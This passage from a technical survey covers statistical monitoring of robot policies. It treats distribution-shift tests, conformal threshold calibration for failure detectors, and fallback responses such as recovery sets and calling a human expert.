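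An engineer with a finished policy can get an upper bound more simply by running the policy in familiar environments that were not used for training. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) takes this approach. At δ = 0.01, a standard margin is 0.07 for 500 trials and 0.21 for 50. PAC-Bayes avoids the extra trials because it computes the bound from the training environments.

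*PAC-DP* (2026) applies PAC-Bayes to diffusion policies and reports higher success rates than standard training, particularly with little data. But it bounds the training loss, which measures how well the network removes noise from actions. This test needs a bound on the failure rate, so it could not use the *PAC-DP* bound instead.

### Two ways to test for a higher cost

Let *U* be the upper bound on the training cost, and *ĉ*_new the average cost of *n* trials in the new environments. The first detector computes a p-value, the probability of an average cost at least this high if the new environments were no worse than the training ones. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. If *ĉ*_new is above *U*, it gives

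$$p \le \exp\left(-2n\,(\hat{c}_{\text{new}} - U)^2\right)$$

The detector raises an alarm if this bound is at most a chosen level, such as 0.05.

The second detector computes a lower bound on the increase in expected cost:

$$\Delta = \hat{c}_{\text{new}} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} - U$$

where δ′ is the accepted probability that the trials are misleading. It raises an alarm if Δ is above zero. The table shows both results for *U* = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04 when every trial fails.

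| Failed trials | Upper bound on *p* | Lower bound on the cost increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.37 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.17 |

After two failures, both detectors would raise an alarm, the second by a very small margin. If the training bound were 0.14, the second detector's lower bound would be −0.04 and its alarm would come after the third failure, as it did with real bowls.

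Each detector also has a reverse test, which compares the trials with a lower bound on the training cost. If the new cost is clearly no higher than this bound, the result is "within distribution". If neither comparison is conclusive, the result is "unknown". Farid and colleagues prove that a detector can never return both "OOD" and "within distribution" for the same trials.

If a policy is reliable, the test may never return "within distribution". The lower bound is *ĉ*_train minus the same margin. For the mug policy, *ĉ*_train was at most about 0.1 and the margin was at least 0.14, so the lower bound is negative or close to zero, and the test would still return "unknown" even after a long series of perfect grasps.

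### Why small increases take many trials

The second detector needs few trials only when the robot fails nearly every time. The next table shows how many trials it needs if the observed failure rate equals the true rate, using the same settings as before.

| New failure rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 11 |
| 30% | 41 |
| 20% | 161 |

If the failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, an engineer would need about 160 trials to have roughly an even chance of detecting the increase. A 90% chance would take roughly 320 trials.

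This number is partly due to Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable costs possible. If each trial can only succeed or fail, an exact binomial calculation makes better use of the same data. With a true failure rate of 10%, the probability of nine or more failures in 45 trials is 3.2%, so nine failures, also a rate of 20%, would justify an alarm at δ′ = 0.04.

### What the false-alarm guarantee means

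The error shares of 0.01 and 0.04 add up to 0.05, so if the new environments are no worse than the training ones, the second detector raises a false alarm with a probability of at most 5%. This probability covers the whole procedure, including the draw of the training environments, the policy and the trials. If an engineer installs one policy in 100 buildings, the false alarms are not independent, because all 100 share the same training bound. If that bound happens to be too low, it is too low in every building.

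Farid and colleagues also describe the 5% as the probability that an environment is within distribution after the detector has flagged it. Their theorem does not show this, because that probability depends on how common worse environments are. If such environments are rare, most alarms can be false even though the guarantee holds.

The guaranteed false-negative rate limits how often the detector returns "within distribution" for environments that worsen performance. An answer of "unknown" does not count as an error, so a detector can meet the guarantee and still fail to flag most of these environments.

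### Experiments with a robot arm

In training, the mugs stood within a square 10 centimetres wide. Farid and colleagues widened the square in steps to 60 centimetres in simulation and tested 20 sets of ten grasps at each width. Both detectors gave stronger evidence of OOD conditions as the failure rate rose. With real mugs and ten grasps per width, they did not raise an alarm until the square was 50 centimetres wide, compared with 40 in simulation. With bowls, they needed only three or four grasps to raise an alarm because the policy failed on most attempts.

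### Experiments with a drone

The drone had to fly through a group of cylindrical obstacles. Its policy received a depth image and chose one of several recorded manoeuvres. The cost depended on *d*, the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle:

$$\text{cost} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{d_0}\right)$$

With *d*₀ = 500 millimetres, a flight whose closest distance to an obstacle was 250 millimetres had a cost of 0.5. Near misses as well as crashes therefore counted as evidence of a problem.

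In simulation, the researchers varied the number of obstacles and the gaps between them, and drew 2,000 sets of ten flights for each setting. With error limits of 5%, neither detector wrongly returned "OOD" or "within distribution" in the main test, but both often returned "unknown" when the cost was close to that in training. Raising the limits to 40% made "unknown" results less frequent.

Farid and colleagues compared their outcome-based detectors with two methods that use only the policy's output. Maximum softmax probability flags an environment if the policy gives no manoeuvre a high probability, and MaxLogit applies the same idea to the scores before the network converts them to probabilities. In one setting with four randomly placed obstacles, the policy did slightly better than in training, with an expected cost 0.02 lower. Maximum softmax probability still flagged every set of flights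 and MaxLogit flagged 98.6%, while the outcome-based detectors flagged 0.1%. However, the two output-based methods flagged more of the environments where the cost had risen only a little than the outcome-based detectors did.

The researchers then flew a real drone ten times in each of several conditions. They generated the depth images from obstacle positions recorded by a motion-capture system. The detectors raised no alarm when there were fewer obstacles, or when the drone moved from simulation to reality without wind. The researchers then used a fan to produce wind of up to about 5 metres per second, and the detectors raised an alarm only when the wind was at full strength. The depth images do not show wind, so a detector that used only the policy's output could not have found this change.

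The detectors did not flag narrower gaps between the obstacles. The average cost was about 0.29 above the training bound, but with ten flights and an error share of 0.04, it had to be 0.40 above the bound to trigger an alarm. This left the lower bound on the cost increase at −0.11. The lack of an alarm is therefore not evidence that the narrower gaps were safe.

### What the robot must be able to do

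The robot must be able to tolerate a few bad outcomes. A graded measure of performance, such as the drone's distance from obstacles, reduces this need when bad outcomes have measurable warning signs.

The trials must also be independent draws from the new conditions. Ten attempts to lift the same bowl in the same position show how the policy handles that bowl, but give little evidence about bowls in general. The training data must also be drawn independently. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) describes the way data are generated as central to any meaningful PAC-Bayes guarantee.

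Finally, the test requires the outcome of each run. A depth sensor can measure the distance to an obstacle, and a camera or force sensor can usually confirm a grasp. A person may need to judge whether a robot has folded a shirt neatly.

### Checking after every trial

Both detectors are designed for a number of trials that the engineer fixes in advance. An engineer would rather check after every trial and stop at the first alarm, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated repeated checking with an ordinary confidence bound that should have been wrong 10% of the time. When they recomputed the bound as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one error quickly rose above 10%.

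A simple correction is to divide the error share among the checks. If check *n* receives 6/(π²*n*²) of the 0.04, the shares add up to at most 0.04 over any number of checks. In the example with *U* = 0.1, the second detector would then raise an alarm after five failures in a row instead of two.

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid most of this loss with bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. Like Farid and colleagues, they ignore harmless changes. They also add a tolerance, so that an alarm is raised only if performance drops by more than, for example, 5 percentage points. They tested the method on simulated data and image classification. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the heaviest consistently caused a harmful drop in performance.

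Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, treat the test as a series of bets that the cost is above a limit *u*. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after *t* trials with costs *z*₁ to *z*ₜ the wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 + \lambda_i\,(z_i - u)\right)$$

where λᵢ is the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier trials. If the expected cost never exceeds *u*, the wealth has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ′ is at most δ′. The detector raises an alarm when it does.

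Suppose *u* = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.04, so an alarm requires a wealth of 25. With λ = 5, each failure multiplies the wealth by 5.5 and each success halves it. Two failures in a row bring it to 30, so the alarm comes as early as in the original test but remains valid under repeated checks. If the failure rate is 20%, λ = 5 is too large and the wealth tends to shrink. With λ = 1.1, an alarm would take about 80 trials on average. The costs don't have to be independent, because the test only requires that the expected cost of each trial, given all earlier ones, is at most *u*. Timans and colleagues tested the method on outlier detection and on predictions that contain several possible answers, not on robots.

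Long periods of good performance can delay these alarms. One version of the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas tracks the average cost since the start. If a robot fails in 5% of its first 1,000 attempts and then in half of its later attempts, the overall failure rate takes another 125 attempts to reach 10%. Starting a new test at every attempt solves this problem but weakens the guarantee against false alarms. The average time to a false alarm is then only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ attempts, or 20 for δ = 0.05.

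Robotics researchers already use sequential tests to compare policies. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes one that accepts graded scores and stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) tested a pass-or-fail version of it in an automated system that decides whether to adopt a new policy. For an improvement of 8 points, this version used 920 episodes on average and detected the improvement 61% of the time. Another sequential test used 700 episodes and detected it 86% of the time. Detecting a small change therefore still takes many trials, even with better statistics.

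### When people can check only a few outcomes

A robot may complete thousands of attempts while people have time to check only a few. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let an automatic judge label the rest and use the checked cases to correct its errors. In its simplest form, the estimated cost is

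$$\hat{c} = \bar{j}_{\text{unchecked}} + \left(\bar{z}_{\text{checked}} - \bar{j}_{\text{checked}}\right)$$

where *j̄* is the average cost according to the judge and *z̄* the average true cost. Suppose a vision-language model finds failures in 15% of the unchecked attempts. Among the checked attempts, it finds failures in 8%, but people find them in 12%. The corrected failure rate is 15 + 12 − 8 = 19%.

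The estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, as long as the checked and unchecked attempts come from the same conditions. Having people check only suspicious attempts would break this assumption. A good judge makes the estimate more precise, so a real increase triggers an alarm sooner. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, language models and a telecommunications task, and proved a limit on false alarms under repeated checks. The method has an obvious use in robotics, but they did not test it on a robot.

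### Predicting costs before the robot fails

Farid and colleagues suggested using predicted costs so that the robot would not have to fail first. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a system that predicts how much a change in the surroundings will lower a policy's success rate. An image-editing model adds the change to ordinary camera images, for example by turning the background red. RoboART then uses the policy's features to compute a nearest-neighbour score for each image. It sets a threshold so that the share of ordinary images scoring above it matches the policy's failure rate in ordinary conditions. The share of edited images scoring above the same threshold is the predicted failure rate.

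The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real arm, with two diffusion policies and 12 changes. Predicted and observed success rates differed by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. With about 20 trials per change, chance could explain much of this error. The predictions also correctly ranked some changes that people might misjudge. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing near the table made little difference.

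Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where RoboART predicted the worst performance. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions as before. But RoboART's predictions rely on an observed relation between unusual features and failure, which may not hold for a new change. It also cannot predict the effects of changes the cameras don't show, such as a heavier object or the wind in the drone experiment.

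Another approach is to run the policy inside a world model, a network that predicts future camera images from the robot's actions. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) found strong correlations between predicted and real success rates with new backgrounds and distracting objects. The policies were harder to tell apart when handling new objects, because all of them did badly.

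World models can overestimate a policy's success in the conditions where a detector most depends on them. *WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to OpenVLA's actions, and the world model greatly overestimated the success of the altered policies, although it ranked them correctly. *WorldFailBench* (2026) examines how policies fail as well as how often. In one of its examples, the robot failed while placing an object, but the world model predicted a failure while carrying it.

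Predicted costs therefore cannot simply replace observed ones in the tests above. An engineer could instead correct them with a few real trials, as with the automatic judge's labels. Those trials would have to take place in the new environment, so the robot would still risk some failures there.

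## Setting the alarm threshold

Unlike the tests on observed costs, a score computed from features or actions doesn't come with a rule for raising an alarm. A squared Mahalanobis distance of 40 may be ordinary for one policy and extreme for another. An engineer therefore has to record the scores while the robot works normally and set the threshold above most of them.

One shortcut is to set the threshold at the mean score plus a fixed number of standard deviations. With three standard deviations, 0.13% of scores exceed the threshold if they follow a normal distribution, and 1.8% if they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail. For other distributions the share can be as high as 10%. Distances and prediction errors often have long upper tails, so the number of standard deviations alone does not determine the false-alarm rate.

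### Counting false alarms by episode

If each step of an episode has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one in 300 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

Reducing the chance of a false alarm in an episode to 5% would require a false alarm rate of 0.017% per step if the steps were independent. Successive camera images resemble each other, so false alarms tend to cluster and the true chance per episode is usually lower than this calculation gives, but the engineer can't calculate it without knowing how the steps depend on one another.

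Treating the whole run as one unit avoids this problem. With a constant threshold, a successful run has a false alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so each run contributes only that score.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets the threshold from successful runs that the engineer did not use to train the policy or the detector. The engineer computes the maximum score of each of these *n* calibration runs, sorts the maxima from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position

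$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where α is the target false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a target of 5%, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest maximum, which is the second largest.

The method assumes that a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every order of the 51 runs is equally likely. The new run's maximum is therefore equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks, whatever the distribution of scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 50th or 51st, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. Setting the threshold at the 48th smallest maximum would raise this probability to 3/51, or 5.9%, and miss the target.

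Some detectors set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the calibration runs without adding 1 to *n*. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures from a graph of the objects in a scene, does this and therefore describes its false-alarm level as approximate. Adding 1 matters most when there are few runs. Guaranteeing a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19 runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses exactly 19 per task, so its threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. Agia and colleagues had only ten calibration runs for their real robot, too few for that guarantee.

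The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that conformal detectors met the bound on average, but many individual detectors did not. PAC-Bayes guarantees directly limit the chance of getting a bad detector. The table shows how much a detector's actual rate can vary with the calibration set when the target is 5% and the runs are independent.

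| Calibration runs | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Largest maximum | 9.1% | 35% |
| 19 | Largest maximum | 5.0% | 14% |
| 50 | Second largest maximum | 3.9% | 3% |

An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5% can set the threshold at the highest score seen in 59 successful runs. To make the threshold depend less on chance, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) splits the successful runs in half at random 32 times. Each time, it sets a threshold on one half and tests it on the other. The final threshold is the average of the 32.

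The tests of VLA-FAIL by Seligmann and colleagues use a 5% target and 20 runs. With these values, the rule also selects the largest of the 20 maxima, so one unusual run can set the threshold.

### Thresholds that change during a run

Normal scores can vary over the course of a task. Suppose a score is usually about 2 while the arm moves freely and about 6 while it grasps. A constant threshold has to be above 6 to avoid false alarms during grasping, so it would miss a score of 5 during free movement, even though 5 is unusual there.

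FAIL-Detect, the detector of Xu and colleagues, uses a threshold that changes with time. It divides the calibration runs into two groups. The first group gives the mean score μₜ at each step and a scale *w*ₜ for how much scores normally vary there. For each run *j* in the second group, the method finds the largest scaled deviation above the mean:

$$R_j = \max_t \frac{s_j(t) - \mu_t}{w_t}$$

It then takes a high quantile *h* of these values, such as the 95th percentile, and sets the threshold at step *t* to

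$$\eta_t = \mu_t + h\, w_t$$

Each run again contributes one number, so the false-alarm bound applies to the whole run if *h* includes the correction for the number of runs. A constant scale *w*ₜ gives a band of equal width throughout. Setting *w*ₜ to the largest deviation at each step in the first group makes the band wider where normal scores vary more. Extreme runs can be removed from that group first if there are enough runs to spare.

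Xu and colleagues used 269 runs for the mean and 629 for the width in the simulated nut task, but only 7 and 23 for towel folding on a real robot. With so few runs, several small values of α select the same extreme run, so changing α may not change the threshold.

Xu and colleagues also tested the band with STAC, which raises alarms late because its running total must pass a constant threshold set from complete runs. With the band, alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings. On the nut task, the average alarm moved from step 352 to step 119, while a successful run took 151 steps on average. Accuracy improved in five settings and worsened in three.

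FIPER raises an alarm only when its observation score and its action score both exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues compared three types of threshold for it. The per-step threshold treats each time step separately, for example by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean at that step. The other two use whole runs. The table shows averages over five tasks and ten target rates from 1% to 10%.

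| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Time of correct alarms (share of maximum episode length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Time-varying band | 72% | 16% | 47% |

The band caught more failures than the constant threshold but also raised slightly more false alarms. The per-step threshold caught the most failures, and caught them earliest, but it has no bound on false alarms per episode.

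A band works well only if a given time step corresponds to roughly the same part of the task in every run. If one robot is grasping at step 100 while another is already placing the object, their scores at that step are not comparable. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* extends shorter runs to the length of the longest by repeating their last score, so a slow but successful run may be compared with runs that had already finished.

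Seligmann and colleagues used constant thresholds because episodes on tasks such as Drawer varied greatly in length. Römer and colleagues likewise found that bands raised more false alarms when the policy did subtasks in a different order or at an uneven pace. A constant threshold also suits small calibration sets because it needs no runs to estimate the mean.

### Smoothing the score

Averaging or summing recent scores prevents a single odd image from triggering an alarm. Suppose a score is normally 1 and the detector averages the last five values. One spike of 10 raises the average to 2.8, while a lasting rise to 4 eventually brings the average to 4. With a threshold of 3, the spike triggers no alarm, and the lasting rise triggers one at its fourth step. The conformal bound still holds if the engineer smooths the calibration scores in the same way before setting the threshold.

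In tests by Römer and colleagues, using only the current score caused false alarms in most successful runs. Smoothing greatly reduced them but delayed alarms slightly. The best smoothing window ranged from one step for random network distillation alone to 45 steps for action entropy alone. One of FIPER's two windows covered 50 steps, longer than any run on two of the five tasks. On those tasks the window never dropped an old value, so the smoothed score was a running total like STAC's.

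### Combining two detectors

If a system raises an alarm whenever either of two detectors does, its false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of their rates. Two detectors with false-alarm rates of 5% each give a combined rate of at most 10%, which they reach if their false alarms never occur in the same run. If the false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 9.75%.

Measured false-alarm rates are often close to this worst case. Agia and colleagues found that, on the box-closing task under ordinary conditions, STAC raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs, GPT-4o in 11%, and the two combined in 14%. On the Drawer task with π0.5, Seligmann and colleagues found rates of 25% for action chunk consistency, 12% for last-layer distance, and 33% for the two combined, although the target for each detector was 5%.

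To keep the total at 5%, an engineer can give each detector a target of 2.5%, but this requires at least 39 calibration runs instead of 19. Alternatively, the engineer can use separate data to put both scores on the same scale, take the larger one at each step, and calibrate this combined score as if it came from a single detector.

If both detectors must agree before an alarm is raised, the false-alarm rate is at most the lower of their two rates, but the system misses more failures. With constant thresholds, FIPER caught 59% of failures when it required both scores to be high. Requiring only one high score raised this to 93%, but also raised false alarms from 13% to 57%.

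### What the guarantee covers

The conformal bound applies to false alarms in successful runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Only the runs have to be exchangeable, as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* points out, so the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way.

The bound does not limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector with random scores would satisfy it by raising an alarm in at most about 5% of successful runs, but would catch only about 5% of failures.

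An engineer with recorded failures can instead set the threshold to limit missed failures. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses labelled recordings of an event to set a threshold that has a chosen probability of catching every occurrence in a new recording. To apply the same idea to failure detection, an engineer could take the maximum score from each of 50 failed runs and set the threshold at the second smallest. The detector would then miss at most 3.9% of failures on average, provided new failures are exchangeable with the recorded ones. If the score separates failed runs from successful ones poorly, a threshold this low could cause false alarms in most successful runs.

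*Foresight* (2026) chooses the α that gives the highest balanced accuracy, which requires examples of failures as well as successes. This α may be much larger than the false-alarm rate an engineer would accept.

The guarantee no longer holds if normal conditions change. In simulation, Xu and colleagues found that bands from ordinary runs still worked after the camera moved by 10 centimetres. On the real robot, the detector sometimes flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones, when the towel was crumpled or a new colour. Successful runs under these conditions were often slower and jerkier, and their scores were higher.

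Römer and colleagues also tested FIPER with changed objects and positions, which helps explain why its false-alarm rates in the table exceed even the highest target of 10%. They set the thresholds on the same runs they used to train random network distillation. The network fits those runs better than new ones, so the thresholds may also be too low.

False-alarm rates were also higher than intended in the earlier tests of velocity-field disagreement (VFD). Römer and colleagues set every threshold for a rate of about 10%, but VFD's observed rate was almost twice that, and the rates for logpZO and random network distillation were more than four times the target. Gaps this large suggest that many successful test runs were not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

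### Recalibrating after a change

Retraining the policy or moving a camera can change the scores, so the engineer should collect new successful runs and set the threshold again. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* also lists worn hardware, sensor drift and changes in how people operate the robot as reasons to recalibrate.

Xu and colleagues tested separate bands for each condition on their real robot. For the crumpled towel, they used four successful runs to set the mean and 13 to set the width. Thirteen runs are too few to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate, since even a threshold set at the largest deviation among them only guarantees 1/14, or 7.1%. Collecting more successful runs is slow when the policy often fails in the new conditions.

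Recalibration can also gradually lower the threshold. If every alarm stops the robot, a run that would have succeeded despite a high score never enters the new calibration set. With a target false-alarm rate of 5% and many runs, the actual rate would rise to about 10% after one recalibration and 14% after two, even if nothing else changed. To prevent this, the engineer can let the robot continue after alarms in some supervised runs and record whether it succeeds.

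If the new conditions are only a different mixture of familiar ones, the engineer can reweight the old runs. Suppose 40 calibration runs took place in daylight and 10 at night, but the robot will now work equally often in both. Weighting each daylight run by 0.625 and each night run by 2.5 gives the two groups equal total weight. Weighted conformal prediction then sets the threshold from the weighted runs, accounting for the weight of the new run as well.

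*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) applies this approach to models that classify trajectories with logical rules, and reports fewer errors beyond the target rate. Reweighting requires a good estimate of how the mixture has changed. It can't help with conditions that are absent from the calibration runs, or with conditions that now produce different scores than they did in those runs.

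### Thresholds that adapt during use

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the error level as new data arrive. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies it to robot control. The system can check whether its last prediction was wrong because the true value becomes known later, for example at the next step. A failure detector often lacks this feedback and has access only to its own alarms.

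Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses what happens when a detector adapts to its own alarms. The threshold *q* changes after each step according to

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

where *e*ₜ is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.095 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when 5% of steps produce an alarm. As long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, the long-run alarm rate is therefore 5%, whether or not the robot has a fault.

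If a fault suddenly raises every score by 1, the detector produces about 1/γ = 10 extra alarms and then returns to its usual rate, even though the fault is still there. Gradual faults are harder to notice. If wear in a motor raises the score by 0.001 per step, the alarm rate rises only from 5% to 6%, however large the total change becomes.

Atarmla also proves that no detector can keep its false-alarm rate for all harmless drifts up to a certain speed and still reliably detect faults that grow at up to twice that speed. For example, a harmless drift may lower the score at the maximum allowed speed while a fault raises it twice as fast. The score then rises at the allowed speed, as it could from harmless drift alone.

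Xu and colleagues suggest adaptive thresholds for future work, but their own robot tests used thresholds set in advance. A cautious method would update the threshold once per episode, and only after a person or sensor confirms success, so that failures could not raise it. The engineer should also record the threshold over time. In Atarmla's model, a lasting fault leaves the threshold higher by about the size of the fault, so a large rise is a reason to inspect the robot even when the alarm rate looks normal.

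## Choosing what the robot does after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the robot can do something better than continue with its policy, and the best response depends on the cause. If a cue leaves the task unclear, as a high variance in PETNet may indicate, the robot should ask for another demonstration. Moving more slowly would not help, because the robot would still carry out the wrong task. If the task is clear but the scene is unfamiliar, the robot can move more cautiously or ask a person for help. If an object has slipped or the robot's actions have become erratic, the robot has to stop, retreat or try again. If performance has dropped over several trials, an engineer should inspect the robot or retrain the policy.

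A detector that combines several scores, such as VLA-FAIL, therefore needs to report which one raised the alarm.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Sinha and colleagues point out in their system-level paper that a robot must always choose an action, even when a monitor indicates that its model is unreliable. Standing still is usually harmless for an arm above an empty table. A drone falls if it cuts its motors, while hovering uses up its battery and requires a working position estimate. An arm holding a load may drop it if the gripper opens or the motors lose power. If the arm freezes while holding a pan over a lit stove, the danger grows with time.

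Landing a drone immediately can also create new hazards, because there may be trees or a road below. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, address this with recovery sets. A recovery set *X*_R is a group of safe states in which the robot can remain by using only the sensors that still work. For every state *x* in the set and every disturbance *w* that the engineer allows for,

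$$f(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w) \in X_R$$

where *g*(*x*) contains the reliable measurements, π_R is the recovery policy and *f* gives the next state. A drone that has landed in a field meets this condition with its motors off, since it no longer needs to detect obstacles. During normal flight, the planner chooses only actions from which the drone can still reach a recovery set within a fixed number of steps.

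The recovery policy must not depend on the perception model, which may have failed. In one of the paper's simulations, an aircraft steered along a runway using a vision model trained on clear mornings. Rain began after 20 seconds, the model's position estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. An alarm would not have prevented this if the recovery policy had used the same estimates.

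### When an intervention is worth its cost

Suppose a failure has a loss of 100 and an intervention that reliably prevents it has a loss of 5. If the probability of failure is *p*, continuing has an expected loss of 100*p*, so the robot should intervene when *p* is above 5%. Most detector scores are not probabilities, but an engineer can convert them by recording how often runs with similar scores failed.

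Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs would fail without help, and a detector has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones.

| When the robot intervenes | Interventions | Remaining failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| In every run | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| After an alarm | 125 | 20 | 2,625 |

After an alarm, the probability of failure is 80/125, or 64%. Without an alarm, it is 20/875, or 2.3%. The first is above 5% and the second is below it, so following the detector is the right decision in both cases.

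With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the detector stops being worthwhile when fewer than about one run in 300 would fail, because the losses from interventions would then exceed the losses from the failures they prevented.

The costs also determine the best threshold. Preventing one more failure saves 95, which justifies up to 19 extra false alarms at 5 each. If a lower threshold raised recall to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 20%, the total cost would fall to 2,350, even though two out of three alarms would be false. This assumes each intervention still costs 5 when there are more than twice as many of them.

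### Slower motion in unfamiliar places

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) gives an early example of a cautious fallback. The robot navigated with a neural network, while an autoencoder checked whether the robot's observations were familiar. In unfamiliar environments, the robot switched to a safe behaviour that did not rely on the network's predictions. In familiar types of environment, the network let it travel 50% faster than the safe behaviour alone. The robot could also improve the network by collecting training data as it moved safely through a new place.

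False alarms do little harm with this kind of fallback. Suppose a familiar route takes 60 seconds with the network and 90 seconds with the safe behaviour. If false alarms make the robot use the safe behaviour on a tenth of the route, the journey takes only 3 seconds longer. An engineer can therefore set a low threshold for the alarm.

Slowing down works for navigation because the robot has more time to notice an obstacle and needs less distance to stop. It is less useful for a robot arm that is reaching for the wrong object.

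### Calling a person

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, developed a rule for sharing control between an expert and a policy that is still learning. The policy is an ensemble of networks, and it may act only if

$$\lVert \bar{a} - a_{\text{expert}} \rVert^2 \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma^2 \le \chi$$

where *ā* is the networks' average action, σ² is the variance of their actions, and τ and χ are thresholds. The first condition limits the discrepancy between the policy and the expert, and the second limits the policy's doubt.

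A discrepancy that is harmless in open space can cause a collision beside a wall, so a single limit on discrepancy will be too strict in some places and too loose in others. The doubt condition is meant to compensate for this. Experts usually avoid danger, so states outside the demonstrations are more likely to be close to it. This reasoning fails where experts regularly work near a hazard, because the policy's doubt may be low there.

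Menda and colleagues report better safety and learning than with earlier versions of DAgger, on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot. The discrepancy condition requires the expert's action for comparison, so a robot working alone can check only the doubt condition. *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that the expert supplies an action at every time step, which reduces the delay when control changes hands. It also means a person would have to operate the controls continuously, even while the robot was acting.

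Ensemble variance is also high when several actions are right. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, replaced it with the loss that a diffusion policy minimises in training. The detector takes the action chunk *a* that the policy has just generated, adds random noise ε to it, and measures how well the policy processes the result:

$$s(o,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left\lVert y - y_\theta\left(o,\; \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,a + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\right)\right\rVert^2$$

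Here *t* is the denoising step, α_t sets the amount of noise, *y* is the correct output and *y*_θ is the policy's output. If the demonstrations go both left and right around an obstacle, a chunk that goes left should still have a low loss. The robot calls an expert when the loss exceeds a high percentile of the training losses. In most tasks, the loss must exceed this threshold twice in a row.

The researchers tested this on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, with policies that succeeded about half the time. The demonstrations came either from one expert or from two experts who turned the block in opposite directions. The table's last column applies the costs used above to 1,000 runs, of which 10% would fail.

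| Demonstrations | Method | Failing runs with a call | Successful runs with a call | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | Diff-DAgger | 83% | 8% | 2,475 |
| One expert | EnsembleDAgger | 100% | 89% | 4,505 |
| Two experts | Diff-DAgger | 100% | 48% | 2,660 |
| Two experts | EnsembleDAgger | 29% | 10% | 7,695 |

With two experts, EnsembleDAgger would cost more than calling a person in every run. Lee and colleagues suggest that the experts' opposing demonstrations made the variance high even on the training data, which raised the threshold so far that unfamiliar states did not exceed it.

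The expert's corrections can also serve as training data, like the demonstrations that SAVE requests. On a real arm, a policy trained with such corrections stacked cubes in 80% of 20 runs, compared with 60% for one trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations. The success rates for loading bread into a toaster were 95% and 80%. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance.

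### Returning to a familiar state

A robot can sometimes recover without a person's help by returning to an earlier point in the task. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) chooses these points before the robot starts work. It uses a vision-language model to find moments in the demonstration videos when the robot has clearly completed a step, such as just after closing its gripper on an object. For each of these checkpoints, the system stores the policy's features from the most typical demonstration.

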